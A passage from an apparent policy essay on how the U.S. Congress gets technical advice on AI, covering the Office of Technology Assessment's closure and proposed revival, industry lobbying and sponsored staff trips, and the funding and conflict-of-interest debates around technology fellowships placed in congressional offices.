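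Some gaps remained, since contractors could come from industry and the law let OTA accept gifts and unpaid volunteers' services. In the late 1980s, advocates of unorthodox cancer treatments complained that the official running OTA's study of them had worked at Memorial Sloan-Kettering, a leading conventional cancer hospital. Gibbons disputed that this made the official biased. The complaint resembles Kwak's idea of cultural capture, except that the alleged influence came from a profession rather than an industry.

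Nobody seems to have measured whether OTA's reports leaned toward business. Gibbons told Reppert that the business community supported the office because it was "technology neutral," but companies would have supported a lenient office as well as a fair one.

OTA's opponents mostly accused it of favoring Democrats. Senator Edward Kennedy was the first chairman of its board, and in 1977 Representative Marjorie Holt, a Republican, resigned from the board and complained that Kennedy dominated the office. Some board members had their own aides working inside OTA. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), the remedy was to distance the politicians from the work. The board became less involved in hiring staff and choosing panels, and Gibbons, who became director in 1979, tried to stay out of partisan fights.

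The evenly split board did not settle the matter, partly because committee chairs requested the studies that the board approved. Democrats controlled the House until OTA's final months, so a House Republican who wanted a full assessment usually needed a Democrat to ask for it. A fair procedure can also produce a conclusion that one party dislikes. Carter's finding helped opponents of a Republican president whether or not it was true, and Senator Jesse Helms was still calling OTA's missile defense work "pernicious and distorted" in 1988.

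The policy analyst Richard Sclove raised a different objection, arguing that OTA gave a misleading impression of objectivity because value judgments shape every study, starting with the choice of questions. If he is right, balancing parties or panelists cannot make an assessment neutral, but it can expose those judgments to people who do not share them.

OTA's distance from politics also had a drawback. According to the Federation of American Scientists, OTA closed because too few members of Congress had ever used it. When Republicans took over the House in January 1995, no Republican had chaired a House committee in 40 years, so hardly any of them had ever been able to commission an assessment. The new majority wanted to shrink government, starting with Congress's own budget.

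Critics said that OTA was slow and expensive and that it duplicated the work of other agencies. A typical assessment took 18 months, and Robert Walker, the former chairman of the House science committee, said that reports too often arrived after the decisions had been made. Warner put the average cost at $500,000 a report in 1984. The duplication argument dominated the 1995 debate. Representative Ron Packard, who managed the spending bill, conceded that OTA "has done a good job" but said the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office could do the same work.

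Representative Amo Houghton proposed moving OTA's functions into the Congressional Research Service, with a budget of $15 million and 50 fewer jobs. The House agreed to a transfer, but the Senate Appropriations Committee objected that a transfer would harm the research service, and the final law closed the office instead. OTA shut on September 29, 1995, with a full-time staff of 143.

Packard's prediction did not hold up well. Congress roughly doubled its requests to the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to 59 in 1997 and 1998, but the number soon fell back to its old average of about 22. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), formerly the General Accounting Office, published 16 technology assessments between 2002 and April 2020, whereas OTA had completed 15 to 20 reports a year. Either the other agencies could not replace OTA, or Congress did not want the work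 enough to pay for it. The second possibility would support the Federation's explanation.

Little in this history suggests capture. Packard's argument was about cost and duplication, and Gibbons had described business as friendly to the office. Even Warner, a critic of the office, wrote that Congress needs analyses "independent of those produced by industry, lobbies, and the executive branch."

### What Congress and other parliaments have now

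GAO is the closest thing Congress has to a successor. Its technology assessments began with a 2002 pilot study of biometric technology at the border, for which it consulted 35 outside experts. In 2019 it created the Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team with 49 staff, who also audit federal science programs and advise committees. The team now has more than 100 people.

GAO pays its own experts and has a strong reputation for accuracy. Critics say its culture centers on audits and its reports contain fewer policy options than OTA's did. No law specifically establishes its technology team, and Congress has directed the team's assessments mostly through reports that accompany spending bills. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would write the team into law and make it permanent. In June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee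 voted to cut GAO's funding by 49%, according to the Center for Study of Responsive Law's *OTA*. Although a committee vote is not law, it shows that placing technical experts inside a larger agency does not protect them from a hostile majority.

The Congressional Research Service answers questions from members and their aides, often in confidence and within days. It has about 600 employees, some 320 of them analysts and attorneys, and no mandate to assess technologies. Confidentiality helps legislators who want candid advice, but it also keeps outside experts from seeing the answers and correcting them.

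Several European parliaments kept offices like OTA. Germany's parliament set one up in 1990 and contracts with an outside research institute to run it. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, founded in 1989, works inside Parliament and specializes in briefings of a few pages. Some European offices also ask panels of ordinary citizens to assess a technology after hearing the evidence, which partly answers Sclove's objection.

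Germany's office studied generative AI within about six months of ChatGPT's release, far faster than a typical OTA assessment.

| Source of advice | Usual time to an answer |
|---|---|
| Congressional Research Service | Hours to weeks, or several months for long reports |
| German parliament's office, on generative AI | About six months |
| OTA | One to two years |
| National Academies | About 18 months, plus six to nine months to arrange a contract |

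### H.R. 10946

The 1972 law is still in force, so Congress could revive OTA by funding it. In 2019 the House voted to provide $6 million, but the final spending law left it out. In February 2022, House Democrats Mark Takano, Don Beyer, Sean Casten and Bill Foster reintroduced a bill to modernize the office (Falls Church News-Press, *Beyer Reintroduces Tech Improvement Act*, 2022), but it did not advance. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats again asked for $6 million, according to Capitol Hill Citizen (2025).

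On October 29, 2026, Takano, Beyer, Casten and Foster tried again with H.R. 10946, this time with a Republican, Jay Obernolte of California. The press release from Beyer's office, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), promised members "unbiased" advice. In it, Casten said he could judge energy technologies himself but could not claim the same expertise on cybersecurity or gene drives, which spread engineered genes through wild populations. Obernolte's support matters because OTA's reputation among Republicans contributed to its closure, although one Republican sponsor offers little protection against a hostile future majority.

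According to *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026), the bill would create a Congressional Office of Technology to report on emerging trends and answer questions within two weeks. The office would coordinate with GAO and the Congressional Research Service to avoid duplicating their work. It could borrow specialists for up to a year while they are on leave from a company, university or research group. The bill does not specify funding. Will noted that Congress had about two months left to pass it, and news reports up to early December mentioned no hearing or vote.

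The two-week deadline addresses the old complaint about speed, but it leaves little room for the procedures that kept OTA's advice honest. A team of three puts in about 234 weeks of labor over 18 months, but only six over two weeks. In that time, an advisory panel could not meet three times, and 100 reviewers could not read a draft. A short answer can still draw on a long study the office has already finished, as Britain's briefings draw on published research, but somebody has to fund the long studies first.

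Even $6 million would be less than a fifth of OTA's final budget in 2019 dollars, but an office can survive a small initial budget. In 1995, Congress also stopped funding the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises on how agencies work. It revived the conference in 2009 with $1.5 million and had doubled that amount by 2019.

The provision for staff on leave could bring back the problem that the office is supposed to solve. *I Want My OTA* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, argues that lawmakers should not have to depend on a salesman's summary of a technology. The group's chief executive also endorsed the bill in the sponsors' press release. Although an engineer on leave from an AI company is not a salesman, she may know that she can return to her job there, and she could find the company's view of a rule sensible without being told to.

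Congress has borrowed specialists before. OTA filled about 40% of its research posts with temporary recruits, and Congress already hosts fellows paid by private groups. There are also good reasons to want people from industry. An engineer who spent last year testing frontier models will know things about how those tests fail that no permanent employee of Congress has had a chance to learn.

OTA could use borrowed experts fairly safely because other people checked their work. Under H.R. 10946, the risk comes from combining borrowed experts with a two-week deadline and no money for permanent colleagues. The sponsors could reduce that risk and keep the expertise by having the office print the expert's employer on each answer, keep borrowed staff away from questions about their employers' products, and publish the answers so that competitors and critics can correct them. They could also require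 a permanent employee to sign each answer, which would require funding for permanent staff.

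## Congressional staff and the companies that brief them

Until Congress has its own office of experts, its aides have to judge most technical claims about AI. Each party hires staff for every committee, and they prepare briefings for the committee's members. Aides in a member's personal office then adapt the briefings to the member's priorities. A House member may employ at most 18 full-time permanent staff for all of the office's work.

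Irwin (2026), in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, reported in October that no House member appeared to employ an aide who worked only on AI. Each office has an aide who handles AI when it comes up, along with several other subjects. The majority party hires most of the committee staff, so an election that changes control of the House also changes who picks most of its few AI experts.

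Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, plans to hire a fellow "only dedicated to AI issues" for the Congress that begins in January 2027. He does not sit on the committees that handle most AI bills, so he cannot count on their specialists. He had already introduced a bill requiring AI companies to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches, and had co-sponsored another requiring them to keep the ability to shut their models down. A specialist could tell him whether those requirements would work. But he is looking for expertise in AI, policy research or national security, so the person he hires may not be an engineer. Irwin does not report who will pay the salary.

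### How many aides, and what they know

In *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (2023), the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University's law school, cites a 2016 survey of senior congressional aides. Of those aides, 81% said it was "very important" to have good nonpartisan experts to draw on, but only 24% were "very satisfied" with what they had.

Congressional committees have lost more than 1,000 staff positions in about 30 years, and the staff of the House science committee shrank by nearly 45% between 1994 and 2016. The Congressional Research Service no longer lends its experts to committees. Only 2% of congressional staff have doctorates, while most researchers at the Office of Technology Assessment had one.

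Most of these counts are about a decade old, and none measures how many aides understand AI. The Brennan Center blames high turnover partly on inadequate pay. The House has since stopped tying aides' pay to members' pay, but AI companies can offer salaries and stock that Congress could not match, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*.

Aides are more confident than these figures suggest. LegBranch's *Staff have the skills to assist Congress, but they need more resources* (2018) reported that most aides surveyed thought their office or committee had the skills to draft bills and oversee agencies. But they were rating their own workplaces, and the question was not about science. An aide could draft a clear clause requiring audits of AI models without knowing whether the audits would find any problems.

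Technical mistakes do not always favor industry. In 2016, legislators from both parties drafted a bill that would have effectively banned end-to-end encryption, which protects private messages from hackers, and privacy experts attacked it. One conversation with a cryptographer might have prevented that error, which more money in government would not have done by itself.

### Who fills the gap

Between 2005 and 2011 Congress spent nearly $1 billion on a "virtual fence" of sensors, radars and cameras that Boeing built along the border. The system did not work properly, and the government canceled it. Signs of technical trouble had appeared by 2007, but the Brennan Center found no indication that anyone raised them during oversight. That year Boeing told Congress that the fence used "proven technology," which a contractor would probably have said whether or not the technology worked.

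Aides now have similar trouble with AI. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that aides come to him with requests like "Hey, my boss wants to do something on AI," and no further direction. Where Congress lacks its own knowledge, it relies on briefings sponsored by companies. Hammond pointed out that Nvidia has many chip experts but also a commercial interest in the rules on selling chips. His own organization helps run a network that takes senior policymakers to San Francisco to hear from AI companies, so even an independent adviser may send an aide back to the industry.

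In 2025 Meta spent $26 million on federal lobbying and Google $16.5 million, while Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million. The two AI developers are catching up. From April through June 2026, Anthropic spent $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million, records for both, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and its lobbyists met lawmakers in both chambers and White House officials. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) described a further spike in the third quarter. Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, the most of any large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

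Company totals include lobbying on subjects other than AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* counts only AI-related work, for which Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million in 2025. Zach Graves, a colleague of Hammond's, estimates that an equivalent of OTA would cost close to $100 million a year today. That would be less than clients paid for AI lobbying, even though the office would study other technologies too.

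Those sums show how much effort companies make but not how many aides they persuade. If Hall and Deardorff are right, much of the money goes to helping offices that already agree with the company. Lobbying reports name the chambers and agencies that lobbyists contacted but not the individual aides, so outsiders cannot use them to compare what an aide heard with what the aide later wrote.

### How badly aides misjudge their voters

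The most direct evidence on how outside groups affect congressional aides concerns what aides know about public opinion, not technology. In August 2016, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes surveyed chiefs of staff and legislative directors, the senior aides who turn information from voters, lobbyists and others into advice for a member (*Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, 2018). They asked the aides what percentage of people in the member's district or state would agree with each of five policies: background checks on gun sales, limits on carbon dioxide, repeal of the Affordable Care Act (the 2010 health insurance law), infrastructure spending and a higher minimum wage.

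They compared the guesses with estimates of actual opinion in each district or state. Most of the estimates came from a statistical method that combines responses to a national survey of around 50,000 people with information about each area's population.

The aides badly misjudged public support for policies in their districts. Support for background checks ranged from 73% to 95% across districts, yet 91% of aides guessed too low. Even Republican aides who expected their bosses to win by only two points were off by about 43 percentage points. On carbon limits, 78% of aides underestimated support. Every Democratic aide underestimated support for repealing the health law, and nearly every Republican aide overestimated it.

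Aides with more years in Congress were no more accurate, though the average respondent had worked there for nine years. Aides in close races were generally no more accurate either. The aides' own opinions did predict error. Supporters and opponents of a policy gave estimates that differed by 17 points on infrastructure to 36 points on guns.

Aides who rated business and conservative groups as more important to them than unions and other mass-membership groups also made larger errors. So did aides whose members received a larger share of their campaign money from the relevant industries. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues call these correlations "at best suggestive." Most business groups in the survey took conservative positions, so the study cannot separate the effect of hearing from business from the effect of hearing from conservatives. Aides who already hold conservative views may also seek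 out both.

Two experiments within the survey give better evidence of cause and effect. In the first, the researchers asked aides to imagine that their office had received letters about a bill, and randomly varied who had written them.

| Who wrote the letters | Aides who thought the letters very or somewhat representative of constituents |
|---|---|
| Employees of a large local company | 62% |
| Ordinary constituents | 34% |
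| Members of a nonprofit citizens' group | 29% |

Because the aides were randomly assigned the descriptions they saw, their prior politics cannot easily explain the gap. But each group contained only 17 to 36 aides, and the researchers had not registered their hypotheses in advance.

The second experiment covered a question that aides might not answer honestly. Half of them saw a list of four kinds of people, such as a union representative or an aide from the other party, and said only how many had given them a new perspective on a policy in the past year. The other half saw the same list plus "a group that provided campaign contributions to my Member." The first half counted 2.84 on average and the second 3.30. The difference implies that about 45% of aides had gained a new perspective after talking with a donor group.

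That estimate is very rough, with a standard error of 27 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from no one to nearly everyone. A new perspective is not necessarily a bad one, since a donor may have told the aide something true and useful.

Only 9.6% of the aides invited to take the survey responded. The 101 respondents came from 91 offices, and 54% worked in Democratic offices, compared with 43% of senior aides overall. The researchers did not measure whether any aide's misjudgment affected a vote. Still, a good poll can correct an aide's wrong guess about voters, but not a wrong impression of how well an AI audit works.

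### What an aide's contacts are worth

Some aides leave Congress and become lobbyists. Lobbyists often argue clients pay former aides for their knowledge of policy and procedure, while critics say clients pay for the aides' access to their old bosses. Comparing the earnings of former aides with those of other lobbyists cannot settle this, because a former aide may have both the knowledge and the access.

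*Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separates the value of a lobbyist's policy knowledge from the value of their contacts. When a senator leaves office, a former aide who now lobbies loses a contact in power but knows as much about policy as before. A drop in the lobbyist's revenue at that moment therefore measures what the contact was worth.

Former Senate aides working as lobbyists lost 24% of their revenue when the senator they had worked for left office, and the loss was larger when the senator was more senior. *The Power of K Street*, a summary by the same economists based on an earlier version of the research, puts the loss at about $177,000 a year for a typical lobbyist's practice, lasting at least three years. The economists considered whether weak aides had worked for politicians already in decline. If so, revenue should have been sliding before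 the senator left, but it dropped sharply at the departure.

Most of the revenue survived. Some of what remained may have been payment for expertise, as lobbyists argue, and some for contacts with other members and aides. The study also measures what clients will pay after an aide leaves, so it doesn't show that aides favor future clients while still in government. It does show that a company hiring a former aide is partly buying access. An aide who learns AI policy at public expense gains expertise and contacts that an AI company would pay for, and Congress has little money to compete.

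### The trip to Austin

Meetings between companies and aides in Washington leave little public record. Sponsored trips are easier to study because House rules require aides and sponsors to report them. On May 26, 2026, a group of House aides flew to Austin, Texas, for a three-day trip paid for by the ITI Institute, a nonprofit whose parent is the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association for technology companies.

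Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, reported that a dozen aides went on the trip, but according to the Clerk of the House's *Sponsor Post-Travel Disclosure Form* (2026), the institute invited more than 70 aides, 12 accepted and received approval, and ten traveled. Three of the ten were lawyers for the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which has jurisdiction over much AI legislation. Others worked for the committees on homeland security and foreign affairs, the select committee on China, and Majority Whip Tom Emmer. The legislative director for Ted Lieu, a co-chair of the House Democrats' AI task force, also went. An aide to another co-chair, Valerie Foushee, accepted but did not travel.

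The aides heard from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Amazon, Applied Materials, Cisco, AMD and Samsung, among others. They met engineers and executives, including AMD's chief technology officer, and many of the companies' government-affairs staff. They also toured a supercomputing center and a robotics laboratory at the University of Texas, and spent 80 minutes at a minor-league ballpark learning how baseball uses AI, including to check ball and strike calls. The agenda listed no speaker from a consumer group or labor union and no session described as covering state AI laws or safety audits, though the aides may have discussed these topics informally.

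The trade association and its members had been lobbying for preemption, meaning a federal law that would override state laws on the same subject. According to Shaw, they also wanted voluntary safety standards and limits on developers' liability. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft that would bar new state AI regulation for three years and require large developers to undergo outside audits. The trade association's chief executive, Jason Oxman, praised the draft and said he looked forward to working with Congress "to advance preemptive federal AI legislation." J.B. Branch of the watchdog group Public Citizen objected that the draft "strips states of their authority" to respond to harms to consumers.

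Shaw wrote that the draft appeared four days after the aides returned, but the trip ended on May 28, seven days before the draft appeared. One aide had approval to stay in Texas until May 31 and declined the sponsor's return flight, which may explain the difference.

Neither gap shows that the trip influenced the draft. The draft ran to 269 pages, and legislators are unlikely to have written much of it in a week. The institute invited two of Obernolte's aides, but neither appears among the travelers, and it invited nobody from Trahan's office. Shaw's headline described the travelers as drafting the bill, but the disclosure forms do not show what part, if any, the committee's lawyers played in writing it. The industry had wanted preemption long before the trip, and the audit requirement is the opposite of the voluntary standards the industry preferred.

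The trip could matter more in the next stage, when committee lawyers help revise a discussion draft. The three who went to Austin will have heard in person how companies see the technology. One of them, a senior counsel, wrote when seeking approval that the trip would educate him about AI "from companies that work in this field" and inform the committee's legislative work. His filing with the Clerk of the House (2026) puts the cost at about $1,774. The committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, certified that the travel would not create an appearance of using public office for private gain, and the Ethics Committee's leaders from both parties approved it.

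The institute said that it alone planned and paid for the trip, that the companies provided only briefings and access to their sites, and that the itinerary included no recreation. It said the purpose was to show aides how American companies develop and use technology. Aides can learn things in a chip factory that they cannot learn from a memo, so the trip may well have made them better at their jobs. But unlike OTA's panels, the agenda did not put the executives beside critics who could dispute what they said.

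Other groups run similar trips. Moore (2025), in *Congressional Staff Mingled With AI Giants Over Summer Break*, described visits and conferences in August 2025 that brought House and Senate aides together with Google, Meta, Palantir and SpaceX. Moore (2026), in *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips*, reported that the Innovative Future Collective, a group that includes lobbyists for OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, had paid for aides to visit San Francisco, Los Angeles and London. A legislature that wanted its staff to see the technology firsthand could pay for such visits itself and choose the speakers.

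### What experts and newspapers report

Trips are one of several channels of industry influence that worry people who follow AI policy. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how the industry influences American policy.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
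| Advocacy | 13 |
| Academic capture | 10 |
| Information management | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

Agenda-setting fits the Austin trip best. Three days on chips, energy and warehouses may leave an aide thinking about how to help the industry build, even if nobody mentions regulation. The experts mostly feared that capture would produce no rules, weak rules or rules that favored some goals over others. Wei and colleagues' recommendations include more technical expertise in government and funding for AI policy work that does not depend on the industry.

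The counts show how many experts mentioned a channel, not how strong it is. Agenda-setting could come up in twice as many interviews as status and still change fewer decisions. People who study AI policy also know some channels better than others. For example, an academic is likely to notice when a company pays for a colleague's research.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, identified 27 patterns of corporate capture from earlier research and media reports. They then looked for these patterns in 100 news articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025, and found 249 cases. The most common involved narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation" and companies evading existing laws on subjects such as privacy and copyright, or interpreting them in disputed ways.

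The study covers four events, the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, so it provides little evidence about Congress. It also depends on what journalists can see, which includes an executive's speech against red tape but usually not a helpful call to a legislative aide. A company that breaks a privacy law may also harm the public without having captured anyone who writes or enforces it.

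Both studies therefore describe channels of influence that experts and reporters perceive, and neither traces an effect on a law. Researchers could look for such effects in Congress by comparing the text of AI bills with the material companies gave the aides who drafted them, much as Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin compared state bills with leaked proposals. But they would need the companies' documents, and the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request records from federal agencies, does not apply to Congress.

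## Fellowships that place technologists in Congress

Around 2013 Travis Moore, legislative director for Representative Henry Waxman, had to work out his boss's position on a cybersecurity bill. Nobody in Congress could answer his technical questions, so he took them to a big technology company. Bordelon (2023), in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, quotes him as saying that this made him "deeply uncomfortable." Moore later founded TechCongress, a nonprofit that has placed technologists in congressional offices as fellows every year since 2016. Fellows are specialists who work in a government office for a limited term, usually paid by an outside organization.

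For an office short of permanent staff, a fellow is free labor, much like the help that Hall and Deardorff say lobbyists provide. Unlike a lobbyist, who chooses which causes to help, a fellow works on whatever the office assigns. A funder could therefore use fellowships to influence Congress only through the choice of fellows, their training, the offices they join or the jobs they hope to get afterward.

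### From application to placement

TechCongress takes eight to ten weeks to choose its fellows. According to TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources*, reviewers read applications without names in the first round, then interview candidates and check references. Fellows spend three weeks learning how committees work and how to write memos, and they visit universities, civil society groups and technology companies to hear different views. They then interview with congressional offices and choose among those that want them. The program hoped to recruit 20 people for 2026, and *Where They're Serving* (2026) reports that 15 took up posts.

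The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, places people in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* describes the process for the 2027 cohort. Applicants answer written questions, sit interviews and complete a short paid work test. Successful applicants train remotely and part-time from January to March, look for a host in April and May, and usually start work in the summer. Most serve for a year and can seek a second term.

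Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023) reported that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay the salaries of fellows in Congress and federal agencies. Horizon will pay its 2027 fellows $130,000 a year and senior fellows at least $190,000, plus $17,000 in place of benefits. In 2023, most fellows earned $105,000. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, said that year that paying too much would attract people unwilling to work for government salaries later, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023).

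Not every fellow is an engineer. Horizon has recruited historians and lawyers, and Washington and Lee University's *W&L Outcomes* describes an economics graduate who went straight from college to the House Energy and Commerce Committee as a Horizon AI policy fellow. Horizon now sends junior fellows only to think tanks. Such a graduate may be very useful to a committee, but the committee still needs someone who can test a company's claims about its model.

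Fellows follow the same House and Senate ethics rules as aides. TechCongress also requires its fellows to sign a statement that they have no conflict of interest, meaning anything that would significantly impair their objectivity or give someone an unfair advantage. The statement covers past and future work, board seats and the financial interests of a partner. The government may also require a financial disclosure form.

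These rules screen people before they start. A recusal rule would apply during the fellowship, keeping fellows out of particular decisions where they have a conflict. TechCongress's listed rules don't specifically require fellows to stay away from bills that affect a former employer, though a host office could impose that requirement.

### Who pays

| Program | Size | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|
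| TechCongress | 15 fellows in 2026 | Foundations |
| Horizon | More than 100 current and former fellows | Open Philanthropy at first, now several foundations and individual donors |
| American Association for the Advancement of Science, AI cohort | Six fellows in 2023 | Five AI companies (about 35%), with foundations, nonprofits and individuals |

Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn, gave TechCongress its first funding. The program now refuses money from technology companies and other corporations, and TechCongress' *About Us* says that no funder supplies more than 25% of the budget. The Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of civic technology projects, lists $2.25 million from the Knight Foundation in 2022, and the Ford Foundation approved $615,000 in 2023.

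Horizon began as a project of Open Philanthropy, a grant maker whose main funders were Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Many effective altruists fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Horizon takes no government or corporate money, according to fundsforNGOs, and says it turns away donors who seem to want particular policy outcomes.

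Horizon's current funders are hard to identify. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings, shows that Horizon received $10.9 million in 2024 from the National Philanthropic Trust and the Vanguard Charitable Endowment Program. Both manage donor-advised funds, which let individuals give without being named in those filings. The money could have come from someone with no interest in AI policy or from someone with a large stake in an AI company.

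Some of the programs also fund others. According to tax filing data in Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, Horizon gave $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). TechCongress says its funders have no influence over which fellows it chooses, how they are trained or which offices they join. Still, a senator who hears the same advice from fellows of two programs should not assume that the programs are entirely separate.

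The AAAS has placed scientists in government for 50 years, mostly with money from the federal government, science foundations and nonprofits. Its AI cohort began when Craig Mundie proposed it to the association's chief executive at a dinner in July 2023. Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, still advised that company's chief executive and also advised OpenAI. He then wrote to friends, many of whom ran AI companies, about paying for it.

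The association set up the program in two months. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of its funding. The six fellows went to the Senate Banking Committee and to the offices of Senators Bill Cassidy, Martin Heinrich, Mark Kelly, Mike Rounds and Ron Wyden. According to the law firm Akin's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023), the fellows' earlier employers included Microsoft, Meta and Google.

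The association said that none of the companies could influence who became a fellow or which office a fellow joined. But Mundie had already influenced the subject and timing of the special class. He argued that without it, no specialists from the program would be advising Congress on AI until the next class began in September 2024. His argument was reasonable, but he was also an adviser to two companies that Congress was considering regulating.

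Two other programs teach people who already work in government. The Foundation for American Innovation runs a Conservative AI Policy Fellowship for mid-career staff from Congress and the administration, and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI holds a yearly boot camp for congressional aides. Transformer describes both programs without naming their funders, and neither program seems to have a published evaluation.

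### The conflict-of-interest argument

Politico's October article reported that Senators Heinrich, Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the Senate's work on AI, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal's AI fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and one of Open Philanthropy's senior staff, Luke Muehlhauser, sat on the board of Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested.

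Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) said that fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have policy interests. He said they also should not draft laws or teach lawmakers about subjects where their funders stand to gain. He told Bordelon, in reference to the AAAS cohort, that most people would be concerned if Bank of America or Chase were paying staff on the Banking Committee.

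Stretton's rule would prevent the conflict, but it could also rule out most of the help fellows provide. Funders usually pay for AI fellows because they care about AI policy, so a strict version would bar those fellows from working on the subject they know. A narrower rule could keep fellows from working on bills that affect a company that pays their salary or recently employed them.

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked only for "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from." He compared Horizon to a hypothetical foundation through which a pro-Israel lobbying group paid for foreign policy aides. Disclosure suits the case of the leaning adviser, whose advice remains useful to a senator who knows about the lean. But when the money comes through donor-advised funds, even a fellow who wanted to disclose everything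 might not know its original source.

Zwetsloot replied that Horizon did not pursue policy goals, screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk or direct them to particular offices. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said that the OpenAI grant had supported safety research and bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from his investment in Anthropic into philanthropy.

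The evidence on whether the fellowship screens candidates for their views is mixed. Open Philanthropy wrote in August 2022 that the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks," but also that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect candidates to hold any particular worldview. Even without screening, applicants may have similar concerns. An effective altruism site listed the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under "Global catastrophic risks," although university career offices advertise the program too.

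Several offices said they, not the fellows, set policy. A spokesperson for Heinrich said his fellow always worked under senior aides, and a spokesperson for Young said his fellow specialized in biosecurity and had limited involvement in AI. Both replies are plausible, but they don't settle the question, because a senator whose fellow was quietly steering policy would probably have said much the same.

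The strongest defense of fellowships is that Congress has not provided an alternative. An aide to Senator Wyden called fellowships an "essential pathway" for underfunded offices and said that money for permanent experts would reduce the need for fellows. Zwetsloot agreed that offices should have their own specialists, partly to keep corporate lobbyists from overpowering them. Travis Moore said technical knowledge makes his fellows "firmer checks on special interests."

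### Criticism from the right

Horizon's early critics mostly feared that Congress would neglect the everyday harms of AI and protect the largest companies. Since 2025, critics on the right have argued that effective altruists are frightening the public into slowing American AI. In November 2025, David Sacks, President Donald Trump's adviser on AI, blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex," according to Fortune (2025).

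The criticism grew harsher in 2026. Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, called the movement's ideology "dangerous" in September. They describe these attacks as a way to discredit worries about AI before they lead to regulation. The Bull Moose Project, the conservative group where Buzzetti works, accused effective altruist groups of using AI safety as a cover for supporting Democrats.

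These attacks target a whole movement, and few mention congressional fellows. The most specific is Robert Schmad's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* (Washington Examiner, 2025), which looked at Horizon's part in export controls, the limits on selling advanced chips to China. One fellow's profile on Horizon's site said she had supported export controls while working for the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025 to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. Banks's office did not say whether the fellow had worked on the bill.

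The timing suggests the fellow could have influenced the bill, but many national security conservatives support export controls independently of effective altruists. Horizon said host organizations fully direct its fellows' work. According to the article, nine Horizon fellows worked in Republican offices and six in Democratic ones, which seems inconsistent with a program that exists to help Democrats. A person close to Horizon said some fellows were skeptical of both export controls and effective altruism.

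The right is also divided over AI rules. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reported in 2026 that more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, signed a letter asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful models before release. A Republican office that wants strict AI rules may therefore be following arguments from its own side.

### When a philanthropy's influence becomes capture

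If AI companies used the AAAS cohort to obtain weaker rules at the public's expense, that would be regulatory capture in the usual sense. The worry about Horizon is different because Open Philanthropy is a philanthropy, not a company in the regulated industry. Export controls cost chipmakers sales, and safety rules for frontier models raise costs for the companies that build them. A philanthropy that persuades Congress to adopt such rules has influenced policy, and may have made it worse, but it has not captured policy for the industry.

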